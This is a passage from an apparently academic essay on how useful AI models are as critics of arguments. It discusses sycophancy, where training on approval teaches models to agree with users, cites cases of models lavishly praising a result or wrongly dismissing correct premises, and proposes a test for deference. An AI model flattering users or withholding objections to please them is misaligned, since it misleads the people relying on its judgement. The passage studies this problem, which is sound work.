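A critic is also less useful if it is too lenient with the person asking. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which can teach models to agree with their users. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Cooper and colleagues (2025) raised this worry and suggested that safety training might also make models less likely to question widely accepted ideas. They found that newer and more capable models were generally better at rating objections, so these effects had not cancelled out the gains. But they did not measure whether a model's ratings change when the prompt reveals which side the user is on.

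The evidence from the Jacobian case is anecdotal and mixed. Some models praised the user lavishly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash called the map a monumental discovery, but the map really was a counterexample, so the praise does not show that they were deferring. Five other models told the user that a correct result was wrong. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one, relying on outdated information over the user's correct premise.

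A direct test of whether a model defers to the user would be to give it the same argument twice, once as the user's own work and once as the work of someone the user disagrees with. If the model found fault with the argument more often the second time, the difference would measure how much it was deferring.

Deference to the user could remove most of the little information that a weak critic provides. Suppose the model that claims to defeat 50% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones withholds half of its objections when the argument is the user's own. It would then claim to defeat only 25% and 30%. The likelihood ratio of survival would fall from 1.25 to 0.75 / 0.7, or about 1.07, so survival would give the user almost no additional reason to believe the argument.
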